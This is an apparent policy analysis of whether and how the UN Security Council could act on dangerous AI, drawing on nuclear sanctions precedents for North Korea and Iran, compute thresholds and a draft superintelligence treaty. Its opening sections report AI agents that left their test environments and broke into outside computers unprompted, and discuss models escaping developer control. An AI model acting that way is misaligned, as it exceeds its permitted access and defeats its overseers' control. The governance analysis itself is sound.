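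The evidence for these incidents is good by the Council's standards. The companies that built the agents have admitted what happened, outside investigators have examined the Hugging Face attack, and no government seriously disputes the main facts. In October 2006 the Council relied on much less evidence, North Korea's own statement that it had tested a nuclear weapon.

A finding would be difficult because the agents did so little harm. Nobody is known to have died, and the Australian agent apparently read health statistics. The Council has held debates on cybersecurity, and members have met informally about ransomware attacks on hospitals, but it has never found that a cyberattack threatens the peace. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which was much more severe than the 2026 intrusions, disabled computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. The United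 States and Britain later blamed North Korea, which was already under heavy UN sanctions, but the Council still made no finding about the attack.

The strongest argument for finding a threat to the peace is that the intrusions resemble weapons tests. North Korea's missile launches of July 2006 also injured nobody, but the Council still wrote that they endangered peace in the region, because they showed what the missiles could do. An agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into a stranger's computers has also shown what it can do, and it did so without anyone telling it to. Bengio made a similar argument when he said the agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human".

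The comparison is weak on intent. North Korea launched its missiles on purpose and meant to launch more, which is why its neighbors were alarmed. The companies say these were accidents, and they have reason to prevent the next one, if only to avoid lawsuits. The Council could therefore reasonably wait to see whether they do. If similar intrusions kept happening in one country after another and the companies kept failing to stop them, that excuse would fairly quickly stop being convincing.

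Washington and Beijing have already accepted that some AI incidents could become national security matters, since they discussed a system for notifying each other of such incidents before their leaders met in September 2026. The arrangement they agreed on is bilateral, while a Council finding would involve thirteen other governments. On the facts known so far, the most the Council could plausibly say about the intrusions is that such incidents are "likely to endanger" the peace if they continue, the wording it used for COVID-19.

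### The planned training run

The other case is A's data center before anything has gone wrong. A plans to train a model far more capable than any that exists, and some respected experts fear that it could escape A's control. The Council has legal room to act, because it has already treated proliferation as a potential threat and restrained Iran over mere "risks", but it would have almost no evidence to examine.

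Governments agree on what a nuclear weapon does to a city. They disagreed about whether Iran would build one, but they could all follow measurements such as how much uranium it had and how highly enriched it was. They have no similar way to measure the chance that an AI model will escape. One government can tell another how many chips a training run will use, which is a rough guide to the model's abilities but little help in predicting whether it will obey its makers. Engineers can test a finished model for hacking skill or deception, but the second government is worried about a model that does not exist yet.

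Experts also disagree widely. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, and more than a third put the chance at 10 percent or higher. The survey is now three years old and its figures concern the whole future of AI, so B cannot use them to estimate the risk of one run in one building. The Council has heard both sides. In December 2024 it heard from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who has long dismissed the idea that AI will take over. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, argued the opposite before the Council in September 2026.

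Suppose B's experts put the chance of escape at one in ten and A's experts put it at one in a thousand. B can argue that even one in a thousand is far too high if millions of people might die, and the arithmetic is hard to fault. But the Council has never stated how probable a danger must be before it counts as a threat, and B would win votes more easily with evidence than with a calculation of expected deaths. Governments also remember that confident assessments of Iraq's weapons programs turned out to be wrong.

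Forecasts did play a part in the Ebola case. The Council feared what would happen "unless" governments contained the outbreak, and a few days after the vote American health officials estimated that there could be up to 1.4 million cases by January 2015 without a stronger response. The epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. This didn't show that the Council had raised a false alarm, since help had arrived and everyone had seen the epidemic. If the Council stopped A's training run, by contrast, nobody would learn whether the model would have escaped. A could always complain that it had lost billions over an imaginary danger, and B could not prove otherwise.

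The companies' warnings give B some support. A developer has no obvious reason to invite sanctions by saying that its product might be catastrophic, so the admission deserves some weight. Bengio acknowledged, though, that many people suspect the warnings are a marketing stunt. He answered that independent experts had confirmed how the agents behaved. That is true of past incidents, but experts cannot confirm how a future model will behave.

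The intrusions probably offer the best way around this. If A's previous model broke out of its test environment and A cannot explain what it has changed, B can show the Council what that model did, rather than relying on theory alone, and ask why a stronger one should behave better. A would have to give an answer, and it might have a good one, such as stricter isolation.

The Council also acted against Iran without proof of a bomb, because inspectors could not rule out hidden nuclear material. B could argue that A should likewise have to satisfy competent outsiders that it will keep control of the model. But no AI treaty obliges A to admit them, and there is no agency whose report the Council would trust as it trusted the IAEA's. The UN's scientific panel can assess published evidence for all governments, and has already issued a brief on how agents go wrong, but it is not an inspectorate.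 The Center on International Cooperation notes that the Council has no regular access to technical expertise on AI.

For these reasons, the evidence alone seems for now to rule out a finding about one training run in the form the Council used for North Korea. The wording used for Iran would fit the facts better. The Council could express concern about the "risks" of A's project and ask A to show that it can control the model. A could then object, as Iran did, that nobody had ever found a threat.

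B could more easily obtain a general finding, modeled on Resolution 1540, that developing AI systems their makers cannot control threatens the peace wherever it happens. Its sponsors would not have to accuse any government or prove that a particular project is dangerous, and they could point to the intrusions, as the sponsors in 2004 could point to Khan. The Council would still have to decide separately whether A's data center was dangerous, as it recognized for nuclear programs in 2009. The governments that objected to its law-making in 2004 would also suspect that the Council was about to impose new duties on every state.

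## What the Council could order about AI

Suppose the Council found that developing AI systems that their makers cannot control is a threat to the peace wherever it happens. It could then impose the same duties on every state, as it did in Resolution 1540, or give orders to one state, as it did to Iran in 2006.

### Resolution 1540 rewritten for training runs

The Council would have to specify which AI training runs its order covered. Governments that regulate AI mostly use compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) performed in training, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that governments were settling on about 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for extra scrutiny, although the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Such rules require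 companies to notify officials and test their models.

Resolution 1540 requires governments to prohibit certain activities, so a proposed ban is a closer model for a Council order on AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a draft treaty that would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require official approval for training between 10²² and 10²⁴. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. They estimate that sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, a thousand would need less than two weeks.

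Keeping the verbs of 2004 and changing only what they apply to gives three duties:

1. States shall not give any form of support to non-state actors that attempt to train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or to acquire, possess, transfer or use one.
2. States shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws that prohibit any non-state actor from doing so, and from attempting, assisting or financing it.
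3. States shall establish domestic controls over these systems and the chips used to make them. They shall account for them, protect them physically, police their borders and control exports.

The ban on support fails because Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity acting without a state's lawful authority, so A can take its AI company outside the ban by licensing it. If A's law merely fails to forbid the training, lawyers could argue either way about whether the company has that authority, but A can settle the question by issuing a license. If the Council closed this gap by counting licensed companies too, the ban would reach much too far, because governments sell these companies electricity, approve their buildings, give them tax relief and buy their products.

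This gap did less harm in 2004, because treaties already prohibited most governments from making the weapons themselves. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention would have violated it by licensing a private nerve agent factory, but no treaty prohibits A from licensing a training run.

The Council could instead allow licenses and set the conditions a government must require companies to meet first. Belfield describes what these might include: notice of the training run, a risk assessment, protection of the weights against theft, audits of the data center, and independent tests before release. This is probably the best fix available, but state A, which wants the model, would still judge whether its own company had met the conditions.

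The first problem with copying the second duty, to pass criminal laws, for AI is the word "possess". Hardly anyone has a good reason to possess nerve agent, but by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. A literal copy of Resolution 1540 would criminalize students who have a model on their laptops. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using these models, and would limit only further training of them, at 10²³ FLOP.

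Removing "possess" would leave the harder problem of defining what is forbidden. Governments have no agreed test for the abilities that B fears. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI with "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That describes the fear well enough, but a prosecutor could not use it, so their draft presumes that anyone who trains AI above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

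A numerical limit is easier to enforce, but it goes out of date. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continues, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² in a little over four years. A limit meant to cap what models can do therefore has to fall. Belfield describes thresholds that rise over time, because they are meant to catch only the few largest systems. The Council would have to choose between these purposes and then keep adjusting the limit. In the draft treaty, the head of a technical body can change the limits immediately, but the governing council must approve the change for it to last beyond thirty days. The Security Council would need a new resolution each time, or a committee with more freedom than the 1540 Committee, where one objection can block a decision.

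The third duty, on domestic controls, would be the easiest to apply to AI, because customs officers can count chips. Belfield notes that each civilian good that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The Council could also borrow rules from Scher and colleagues, which would require every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) to be in a declared facility. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

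However, nearly all of this equipment has lawful civilian uses. Belfield and his co-authors have estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so the Council could leave ordinary electronics alone. But it could not separate dangerous AI chips from harmless ones. Enrichment to 90 percent suggests that uranium is meant for weapons, whereas the same AI chips can train a dangerous model or translate text.

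Scher and colleagues suggest one way to tell the uses apart. With 2025 methods, chips training a model have to exchange far more data than chips running a finished one, so slow cables between them would prevent training but still let the chips run finished models. They warn that developers' methods may change. Once training is over, the third duty protects very little, since a developer can send the weights abroad over the internet without passing through border controls.

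### Adding AI to the existing resolution

Punzi (2024) argues in *New technologies and AI* that the Council should widen Resolution 1540 to cover the effect of AI on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction. On Punzi's reading, the resolution now covers an AI system only if it is a "means of delivery" designed to deliver such weapons. Technology with both civilian and military uses seems to fall outside it.

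Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, also argues that the resolution does not already cover AI. AI can improve a delivery system but is not one itself. Governments have always understood "related materials" to mean things like toxins, chemical ingredients and specialized equipment, not AI.

Nicolini is right about what governments have done, but both writers give too little weight to the definition of related materials, which includes technology on national control lists. A government that listed a biology model capable of helping to design a pathogen would have a decent argument that Resolution 1540 already obliges it to control that model. It is unclear whether its list would bind any other government.

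Punzi also suggests that AI could become a weapon of mass destruction, for example by producing propaganda that subverts democracies. This goes too far, because Paragraph 2 would then require every state to punish private possession of a text generator. Punzi's concern about cyberattacks is better supported. In late 2023 OpenAI rated the help its models gave to attackers as "medium", and in September 2026 it placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at its "Critical" level for cyber capabilities for the first time.

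Nicolini sets out two options. The Council could amend Resolution 1540 to cover AI, autonomous systems and "cyber-AI tools", and have the 1540 Committee oversee them. Or it could pass a new resolution that defines AI-enabled weapons, requires states to control access to cloud computing for AI training, and sets up international oversight of private developers. Nicolini thinks an amendment would avoid the political complications of a new text, though it might overstretch the 2004 mandate and meet resistance from technologically advanced states. But an amendment needs the same nine votes as a new resolution and can be vetoed in the same way. It would also let governments that have disliked Resolution 1540 since 2004 reopen it, so a separate text seems safer.

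Neither route would do much about A's data center. Nicolini's main case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that may have chosen its own targets in Libya in 2020, although this is disputed. The proposed definition of an AI-enabled weapon covers any system in which AI supports targeting, navigation, surveillance or analysis. That might include a border camera, but it would not include an unfinished general-purpose model. Even the Libyan case fits Resolution 1540 badly. Nicolini calls the drone's users militias and therefore non-state actors, but Turkey was arming the UN-recognized government, and forces fighting under that government's authority would not count as non-state actors under the resolution.

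### Who would report a breach

When the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, it could draw on the IAEA's work, but no such agency exists for AI. The 1540 Committee is a poor substitute because it relies mainly on what governments report about themselves.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor whether companies and governments follow them, and help spread the technology's benefits. It would grow out of the government institutes that already test advanced models, and inspections of data centers would come last. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its model agreement on inspections came only in the early 1970s. Membership is a more serious weakness. Belfield thought an agency of American allies was more likely to exclude China than include it, and China would hardly accept a report from an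 agency that excluded it as grounds for sanctions.

The Council could create its own inspection body, as it did for Iraq in 1991. But Iraq had just lost a war and had to accept inspections as a condition of the ceasefire.

Inspectors could probably find A's data center. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect that those below 100 would be quite difficult to find. Learning what the chips are doing would be harder, and would require cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and permission to rerun samples of the work that A had declared. Chips that could report reliably on their own use would probably take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to work inside the data center, and they could enter only if A let them in.

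### Sanctions on one state

The Council could avoid several of these problems by naming A in an order. It could then describe one data center and one planned model instead of writing a general definition. A's license to its company would not matter, because the order would go to A itself. The obvious sanction is an embargo on AI chips and the machines that make them.

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips, chiefly to China, and several allies later joined in. Belfield would build on these controls with a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states that the new AI agency had found compliant. The Council could ban such sales to A alone, and every UN member, including C, would have to obey.

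An embargo would work slowly, however. A already has the chips for the current run, so the Council would also have to order A to stop it. Belfield argues that governments cannot stockpile AI chips for long, because new generations make them obsolete within months or years. That would hurt A's later projects, but if training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, after two years A's old chips could train a model that would have needed nine times as many chips at the start. A could also rent computing power in other countries, so the Council would have to ban that too.

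Civilian exceptions to a ban on chip imports would be difficult to police. The Iran resolutions allowed supplies for the power reactor at Bushehr, and inspectors could see whether the fuel went there. If the Council let a state import chips for its hospitals, the state could switch them to training AI models without moving them.

Most of the best chips come from Taiwan, which is not a UN member. Taiwan already admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. A chip embargo would depend on Taiwan's cooperation, and probably on American pressure to secure it.

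The Council would need evidence of three things about A. Satellite images, electricity use and chip sales could show that A has a very large data center. To show that A is training a new model there, and not just serving customers, B would need insiders, leaked documents or A's own announcements. The new model's danger would be hardest to prove, and B's best evidence would be what A's previous model had done.

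The Council could make this easier by proceeding as it did with Iran. It could order A under Article 40 to declare the run and admit outside experts, and impose the embargo only if A refused. Every member could verify a refusal, but few could judge a forecast of what the model will do. However, A, unlike Iran, has signed no treaty on inspections, so its refusal might mean only that it wanted to protect its trade secrets.

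### Enforcement in the draft superintelligence agreement

A treaty could supply the definition, the inspectors and the duty to admit them. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains all three, but it also allows its members to use force. Article I allows only parties to own or operate AI chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI sets a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. Advanced non-AI chips may be sold to those states only if the treaty's technical body authorizes and tracks the sale. Outsiders could still rent monitored computing power inside member states, though Scher and colleagues say members could end this too. A party that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, permanently disable its large clusters or remove them from its territory.

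An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, decides by consensus whether a party has violated the agreement. The Council may require more monitoring, make the party give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Under Article XII, these include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware. Any party may take them if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is violating the agreement's limits in order to develop superintelligence, or imminently intends to.

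The actions must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly explain their purpose and the conditions under which they will stop. It may not use them to annex territory or change a regime. The draft does not require advance approval, but the Executive Council reviews each action afterward. The other parties promise not to retaliate or treat an action that meets these requirements as aggression.

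The Security Council has a small part in this. The examples given of steps that should come before a Protective Action are trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and, last, an "Appeal to the UN Security Council for action". Parties may skip all of these steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that the Executive Council could refer its recommendations to the Security Council, as the governing body of the Chemical Weapons Convention can.

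Article XII bases Protective Actions on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the Charter, and says that the scale and speed of the danger may require acting first. This is the argument that a training run justifies force before any attack, and putting it in a treaty does not make it stronger. If state A has not signed, the parties' promise not to call a strike an act of aggression cannot take away A's rights under Article 2(4) of the Charter, which has priority over the treaty under Article 103. If A has signed, the parties could claim that it agreed to be attacked, but lawyers dispute whether a state can consent to this in advance.

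The precedents in the notes are also weaker than they look. Scher and colleagues list the Council's sanctions on Iran alongside the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the air strikes of June 2025, but the Council authorized only the sanctions. They cite Resolution 1718 on North Korea to show that a state remains subject to protective action after leaving a treaty. The Council limited that resolution to non-military measures under Article 41, so it is a precedent for sanctions and not for bombing.

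The Council could bind states that never signed this agreement, which the agreement's members cannot do. If the permanent members were willing, the Council could turn the presumption of denial into an embargo under Article 41 and order every state to admit the inspectors. It could leave out Article XII, and with it any permission to use force.

### The limits of the nuclear analogy

Most of these proposals copy institutions that governments built to control nuclear technology. Belfield reports three main criticisms of this comparison. The first is that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on AI. Belfield replied in 2024 that leading states agreed to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security. They may still agree, but the United States has since told the Security Council that it rejects new global controls.

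A second criticism is that AI is software, so inspectors cannot weigh it as they can uranium. Belfield answers that although the finished model is intangible, the process of making it is physical. By 2030 the largest training run could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. This is a good answer during training, but the comparison with uranium is much weaker afterward. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so nothing would be missing from the owner's records, as it would be if uranium were stolen.

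Other critics say that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful, which seems fair by the standards of arms control. Scher and colleagues credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, but note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. The world has lived with those four failures, but if a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, as Scher and colleagues believe, rules that worked as well as the nuclear ones would not be good enough. If they are wrong about the danger, much of what they propose is disproportionate.

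Belfield also expects the chip agreement to cause resentment, as the nuclear treaty did, by dividing states into those that may have a technology and those that may not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might object. Restricting chips would also reward anyone who found a way to train powerful models with fewer of them. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, and inspectors have relied on that for decades, but nobody knows the minimum amount of compute for a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues observe that people learn from far less data than today's models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible. Their proposal would therefore also require governments to restrict research into better training methods. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear research, but it has never told all states what their scientists may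 not study.

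## Vetoes, enforcement and the permanent members' own programs

Governments would have to enforce any Council order about AI for years after the vote. All five permanent members voted for every round of sanctions on North Korea and Iran. But in March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel that reported violations of the North Korea sanctions, and in September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the one for Iran. By then Council members no longer agreed on whether the Iran sanctions were in force.

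### What sanctions did to North Korea

The Council answered each of North Korea's six nuclear tests with a resolution that tightened the sanctions. The yields below are outside estimates in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

| Nuclear test | Estimated yield | Council's response | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | Under 1 | Resolution 1718, 14 October 2006 | 5 |
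| 25 May 2009 | A few | Resolution 1874, 12 June 2009 | 18 |
| 12 February 2013 | About 10 | Resolution 2094, 7 March 2013 | 23 |
| 6 January 2016 | About 10 | Resolution 2270, 2 March 2016 | 56 |
| 9 September 2016 | 15 to 25 | Resolution 2321, 30 November 2016 | 82 |
| 3 September 2017 | Over 100 | Resolution 2375, 11 September 2017 | 8 |

North Korea's bombs grew more powerful over eleven years of sanctions, so the resolutions did not stop the program. As far as outsiders know, the country has not tested a nuclear weapon since 2017. The much harsher sanctions of that year may not be the reason. Kim Jong Un announced in April 2018 that he no longer needed tests, which is believable given the size of the 2017 explosion. He resumed missile tests in 2019.

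The sanctions of 2016 and 2017 hurt North Korea's economy. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's exports fell by 86 percent in 2018 and that its economy shrank by about 4 percent, its worst year since the 1990s. This depended mostly on China, which accounts for more than nine tenths of North Korea's trade and at first enforced the new bans. The best evidence that Kim felt the pressure is his offer in Hanoi in February 2019 to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex if President Trump lifted the main sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Trump wanted more, and the talks collapsed, so the sanctions gave the United States leverage but did not produce an agreement.

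After Resolution 2397, the Council stopped tightening sanctions on North Korea. The resolution promised further oil cuts if North Korea launched another intercontinental-range missile, and the country launched several in 2022. On 26 May that year, thirteen members voted for a draft that would have lowered the limits on oil, but Russia and China vetoed it.

### The panel that Russia ended

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the yearly renewal of the panel of experts on North Korea. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. Russia had wanted the Council to set an end date for the sanctions, and said the panel had come to serve Western interests. Russia's critics pointed out that it was by then firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine, and that the panel was investigating the arms deliveries.

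Russia could close the panel with a single veto because the panel's mandate expired every year unless the Council renewed it. The sanctions have no end date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. The Council has therefore been unable to tighten or lift the sanctions since 2017.

In October 2024, eleven governments set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team relies on information from those governments and on public sources. Before publishing *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), it gave 35 countries advance notice and a chance to reply.

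That report covers the order in Resolution 2397 to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. The *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, published by the British foreign ministry, gives the team's estimate that between 35,600 and 101,280 are still abroad, nearly all in China and Russia, and that they earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. American officials had put the number at roughly 100,000 before the ban, so the ban may have removed anywhere from none of the workers to nearly two thirds of them. Even a careful investigation cannot establish much more than that when the two main host governments will not help.

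The team's findings also carry less weight than the panel's did. The UN panel included Russian and Chinese experts, so a government it accused could not easily dismiss it as a Western project. The monitoring team has no such members and no UN mandate. North Korea's foreign ministry called the team's report illegal and rejected the UN resolutions as well, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026). In late October 2026 the eleven governments and the European Union issued another statement supporting the sanctions. North Korea replied that pressure would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

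### What sanctions did to Iran, and how snapback works

The outcome in Iran was better, at least for a while. Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013 while the Council was adding sanctions. It accepted limits in 2015, after American and European sanctions had cut its oil exports by about half, and then removed some two thirds of its centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium. Nobody can separate the effect of the UN sanctions from that of the oil sanctions, though the UN sanctions made it easier for Europe to impose its own.

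The Iran nuclear agreement depended on its members continuing to comply. Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was complying, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the agreement's limits one after another.

The negotiators had foreseen that Iran might cheat. They also knew that if the Council had to vote to bring sanctions back, Russia or China could veto the resolution. The snapback procedure in paragraphs 11 and 12 of Resolution 2231 therefore works the other way round:

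1. A state that takes part in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. The Council has thirty days to vote on a draft that would keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the draft fails, the old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich time at the end of the thirtieth day.

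A permanent member can restore the sanctions by vetoing the draft resolution that would keep them lifted. Sedehi, in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a "reverse veto". Russia and China accepted it when they voted for Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously.

The first dispute over the procedure came in August 2020, when the United States tried to use it two years after leaving the agreement. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council's president took no action.

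### Whether the Iran sanctions returned in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which were still participants, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. South Korea, which held the presidency, put the required draft to a vote on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026, to leave time for talks, and the members voted exactly as they had a week earlier. Both drafts fell five votes short of the nine they needed, so the three Western permanent members did not need their vetoes to defeat them.

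Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions on Iran were due to return at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September. That was midnight GMT, so some accounts give the date as 28 September.

Russia, China and Iran say the UN sanctions did not return. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025 and ended the sanctions for good. After the second vote, Russia's delegate told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Sedehi sets out their three arguments.

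They say that the Europeans did not negotiate in good faith, because they went ahead even though Iran had signed a new cooperation agreement with the IAEA on 9 September. The Europeans answered that Iran still had not resumed cooperation or accounted for its uranium.

They also say that the Europeans skipped steps. Under paragraph 36 of the nuclear agreement, a complaint goes to a joint commission, then to foreign ministers, then to an advisory board and back to the commission, which takes about fifty days. A participant may turn to the Council only after that. The Europeans began this process in 2020, but according to Sedehi the commission never met on it. The Europeans had earlier made the same complaint about Iran, when it reduced its compliance without finishing the process.

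Finally, they say that states which broke the agreement cannot use its remedies, and that the Europeans broke it by going along with American sanctions and imposing some of their own. International judges have been wary of this "clean hands" argument, and Sedehi thinks it works better as a point about reciprocity and good faith.

The complaint about skipped steps is the most serious of these. But paragraph 11 of the resolution requires only a notification from a participant that believes there has been a serious breach, and the British delegate relied on that wording. The steps are in the agreement annexed to the resolution, but the Council did not make them a condition of the vote. The European reading is therefore stronger, though not by so much that the other side must be arguing in bad faith. The UN Secretariat adopted the European reading and put the sanctions list back on its website.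 Russia objected that the Secretariat should not take sides, and no court has jurisdiction to settle the matter.

State C, which wants to sell machinery to Iran, can now choose which account of the sanctions to follow, a choice it should not have. The Secretariat's position implies that the sale may break a binding order. Russia and China say there is no order, and their own companies may sell the machinery if C's do not. Sedehi expects that many states may use the dispute as a reason not to apply the sanctions.

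### The committee, the referral and the vetoes of September 2026

Snapback was designed to prevent a permanent member from blocking the return of the sanctions, and formally it succeeded. But it does not prevent members from blocking the committee that administers them. The 1737 Committee, named after the resolution that created it, decides by consensus, even on its meeting agendas. Russia and China can therefore keep it from listing a company, examining a violation or meeting at all. The committee also had no chair in 2026 because of the wider deadlock over appointments.

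The two could not keep the subject out of the Council chamber, because a vote on the agenda is procedural. In March and again in June 2026 they objected to the regular meeting on the committee, but the Council voted eleven to two to hold it, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. At the June meeting, Liberia proposed that the Secretary-General's staff report on the sanctions until the members settled their dispute, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. That would have avoided the consensus rule, but nothing suggests the Council took up the proposal.

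On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board of Governors referred Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years, for breaking its inspection obligations. Arab News reported that the vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and that China, Niger and Russia voted against. France's ambassador said that Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for about ten nuclear devices. A similar referral in 2006 led within months to the Council's first binding order to Iran.

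Eight days later the Council voted on an American draft to extend the Iran panel of experts for a year. Eleven members voted for it, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. The panel's mandate had returned with the sanctions, but the panel had no experts. Members had to agree on them, and The National reported that China and Russia had rejected all eight candidates the Secretariat put forward in April. The veto ended the panel's mandate, but Britain's ambassador said the sanctions themselves were unaffected.

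The American delegate said the panel would have exposed forbidden military dealings between Iran and its partners. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported the specific charges that Russia had repeatedly bought short-range missiles from Iran and had supplied it with attack helicopters in January 2026. The United States was at war with Iran, so it is not a neutral source. But if the charges are even partly right, Russia had a vote on whether the panel could investigate Russia's own dealings.

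The United States had itself made evidence about Iran's nuclear program harder to obtain. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025 because of Israeli and American air strikes, and has not been able to verify the country's enriched uranium since. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Little has changed since then. In a General Assembly debate on 1 October, the American ambassador promised an independent multinational panel on Iran, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). The panel would presumably resemble the North Korea team. The Council discussed the referral on 27 October, again after a vote of eleven to two on the agenda. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* described the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions.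 In November, Russia, China and Iran told the IAEA's board that inspections could fully resume only after the fighting had ended and Iran had "convincing guarantees" against further attacks, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*.

### When the developers' own governments hold the veto

Russia and China were protecting other countries in these disputes. The difficulty is more direct for AI, because the companies that build the most capable systems are nearly all American or Chinese. The United States or China could veto an order to stop a training run on its own territory, even if the other fourteen Council members voted for it. An American company's data center in a smaller country would probably have some of the same protection.

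Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but this would not help B because the rule does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII. In 1944 Britain and the United States wanted the rule to apply more widely, while the Soviet Union wanted no such rule. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the present text at Yalta in February 1945. A permanent member that was party to a dispute would have to abstain when the Council proposed a settlement, but could vote on sanctions or force. The founders assumed that trying to coerce a great power would mean another world war, and they preferred that the Council do nothing.

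B could bring A's data center to the Council as a dispute under Chapter VI, insist that A abstain, and ask for an investigation under Article 34. But the duty to abstain applies only to a "dispute", and A could say that this is a general "situation" to which it is not a party. Nobody outside the Council can overrule A, and past practice supports its position. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its own actions in Crimea that did not invoke Chapter VII, and hardly any member argued that it had to abstain. If B won this argument, the Council could send investigators and recommend terms, but whether A would have to let the investigators in is disputed, and A could ignore the terms.

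Critics of the veto have had one modest success, a rule in force since April 2022 that requires the General Assembly to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. The debate of 1 October 2026 took place under it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Takes Step to Put UN Veto Users under Global Spotlight* notes that the change does not limit the veto. Permanent members have to explain themselves in public, and Russia and China did so over Iran without apparent discomfort.

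### A general resolution that all five could accept

The most likely resolution on AI is one that no permanent member expects to harm its own interests. Resolution 1540 passed unanimously because it was aimed mainly at non-state groups and did not restrict the permanent members' nuclear arsenals. The United States and China similarly share an interest in keeping dangerous AI models away from terrorists and criminals. A resolution on that subject could require all 193 member states, including those two, to pass laws, protect model weights from theft and control chip exports.

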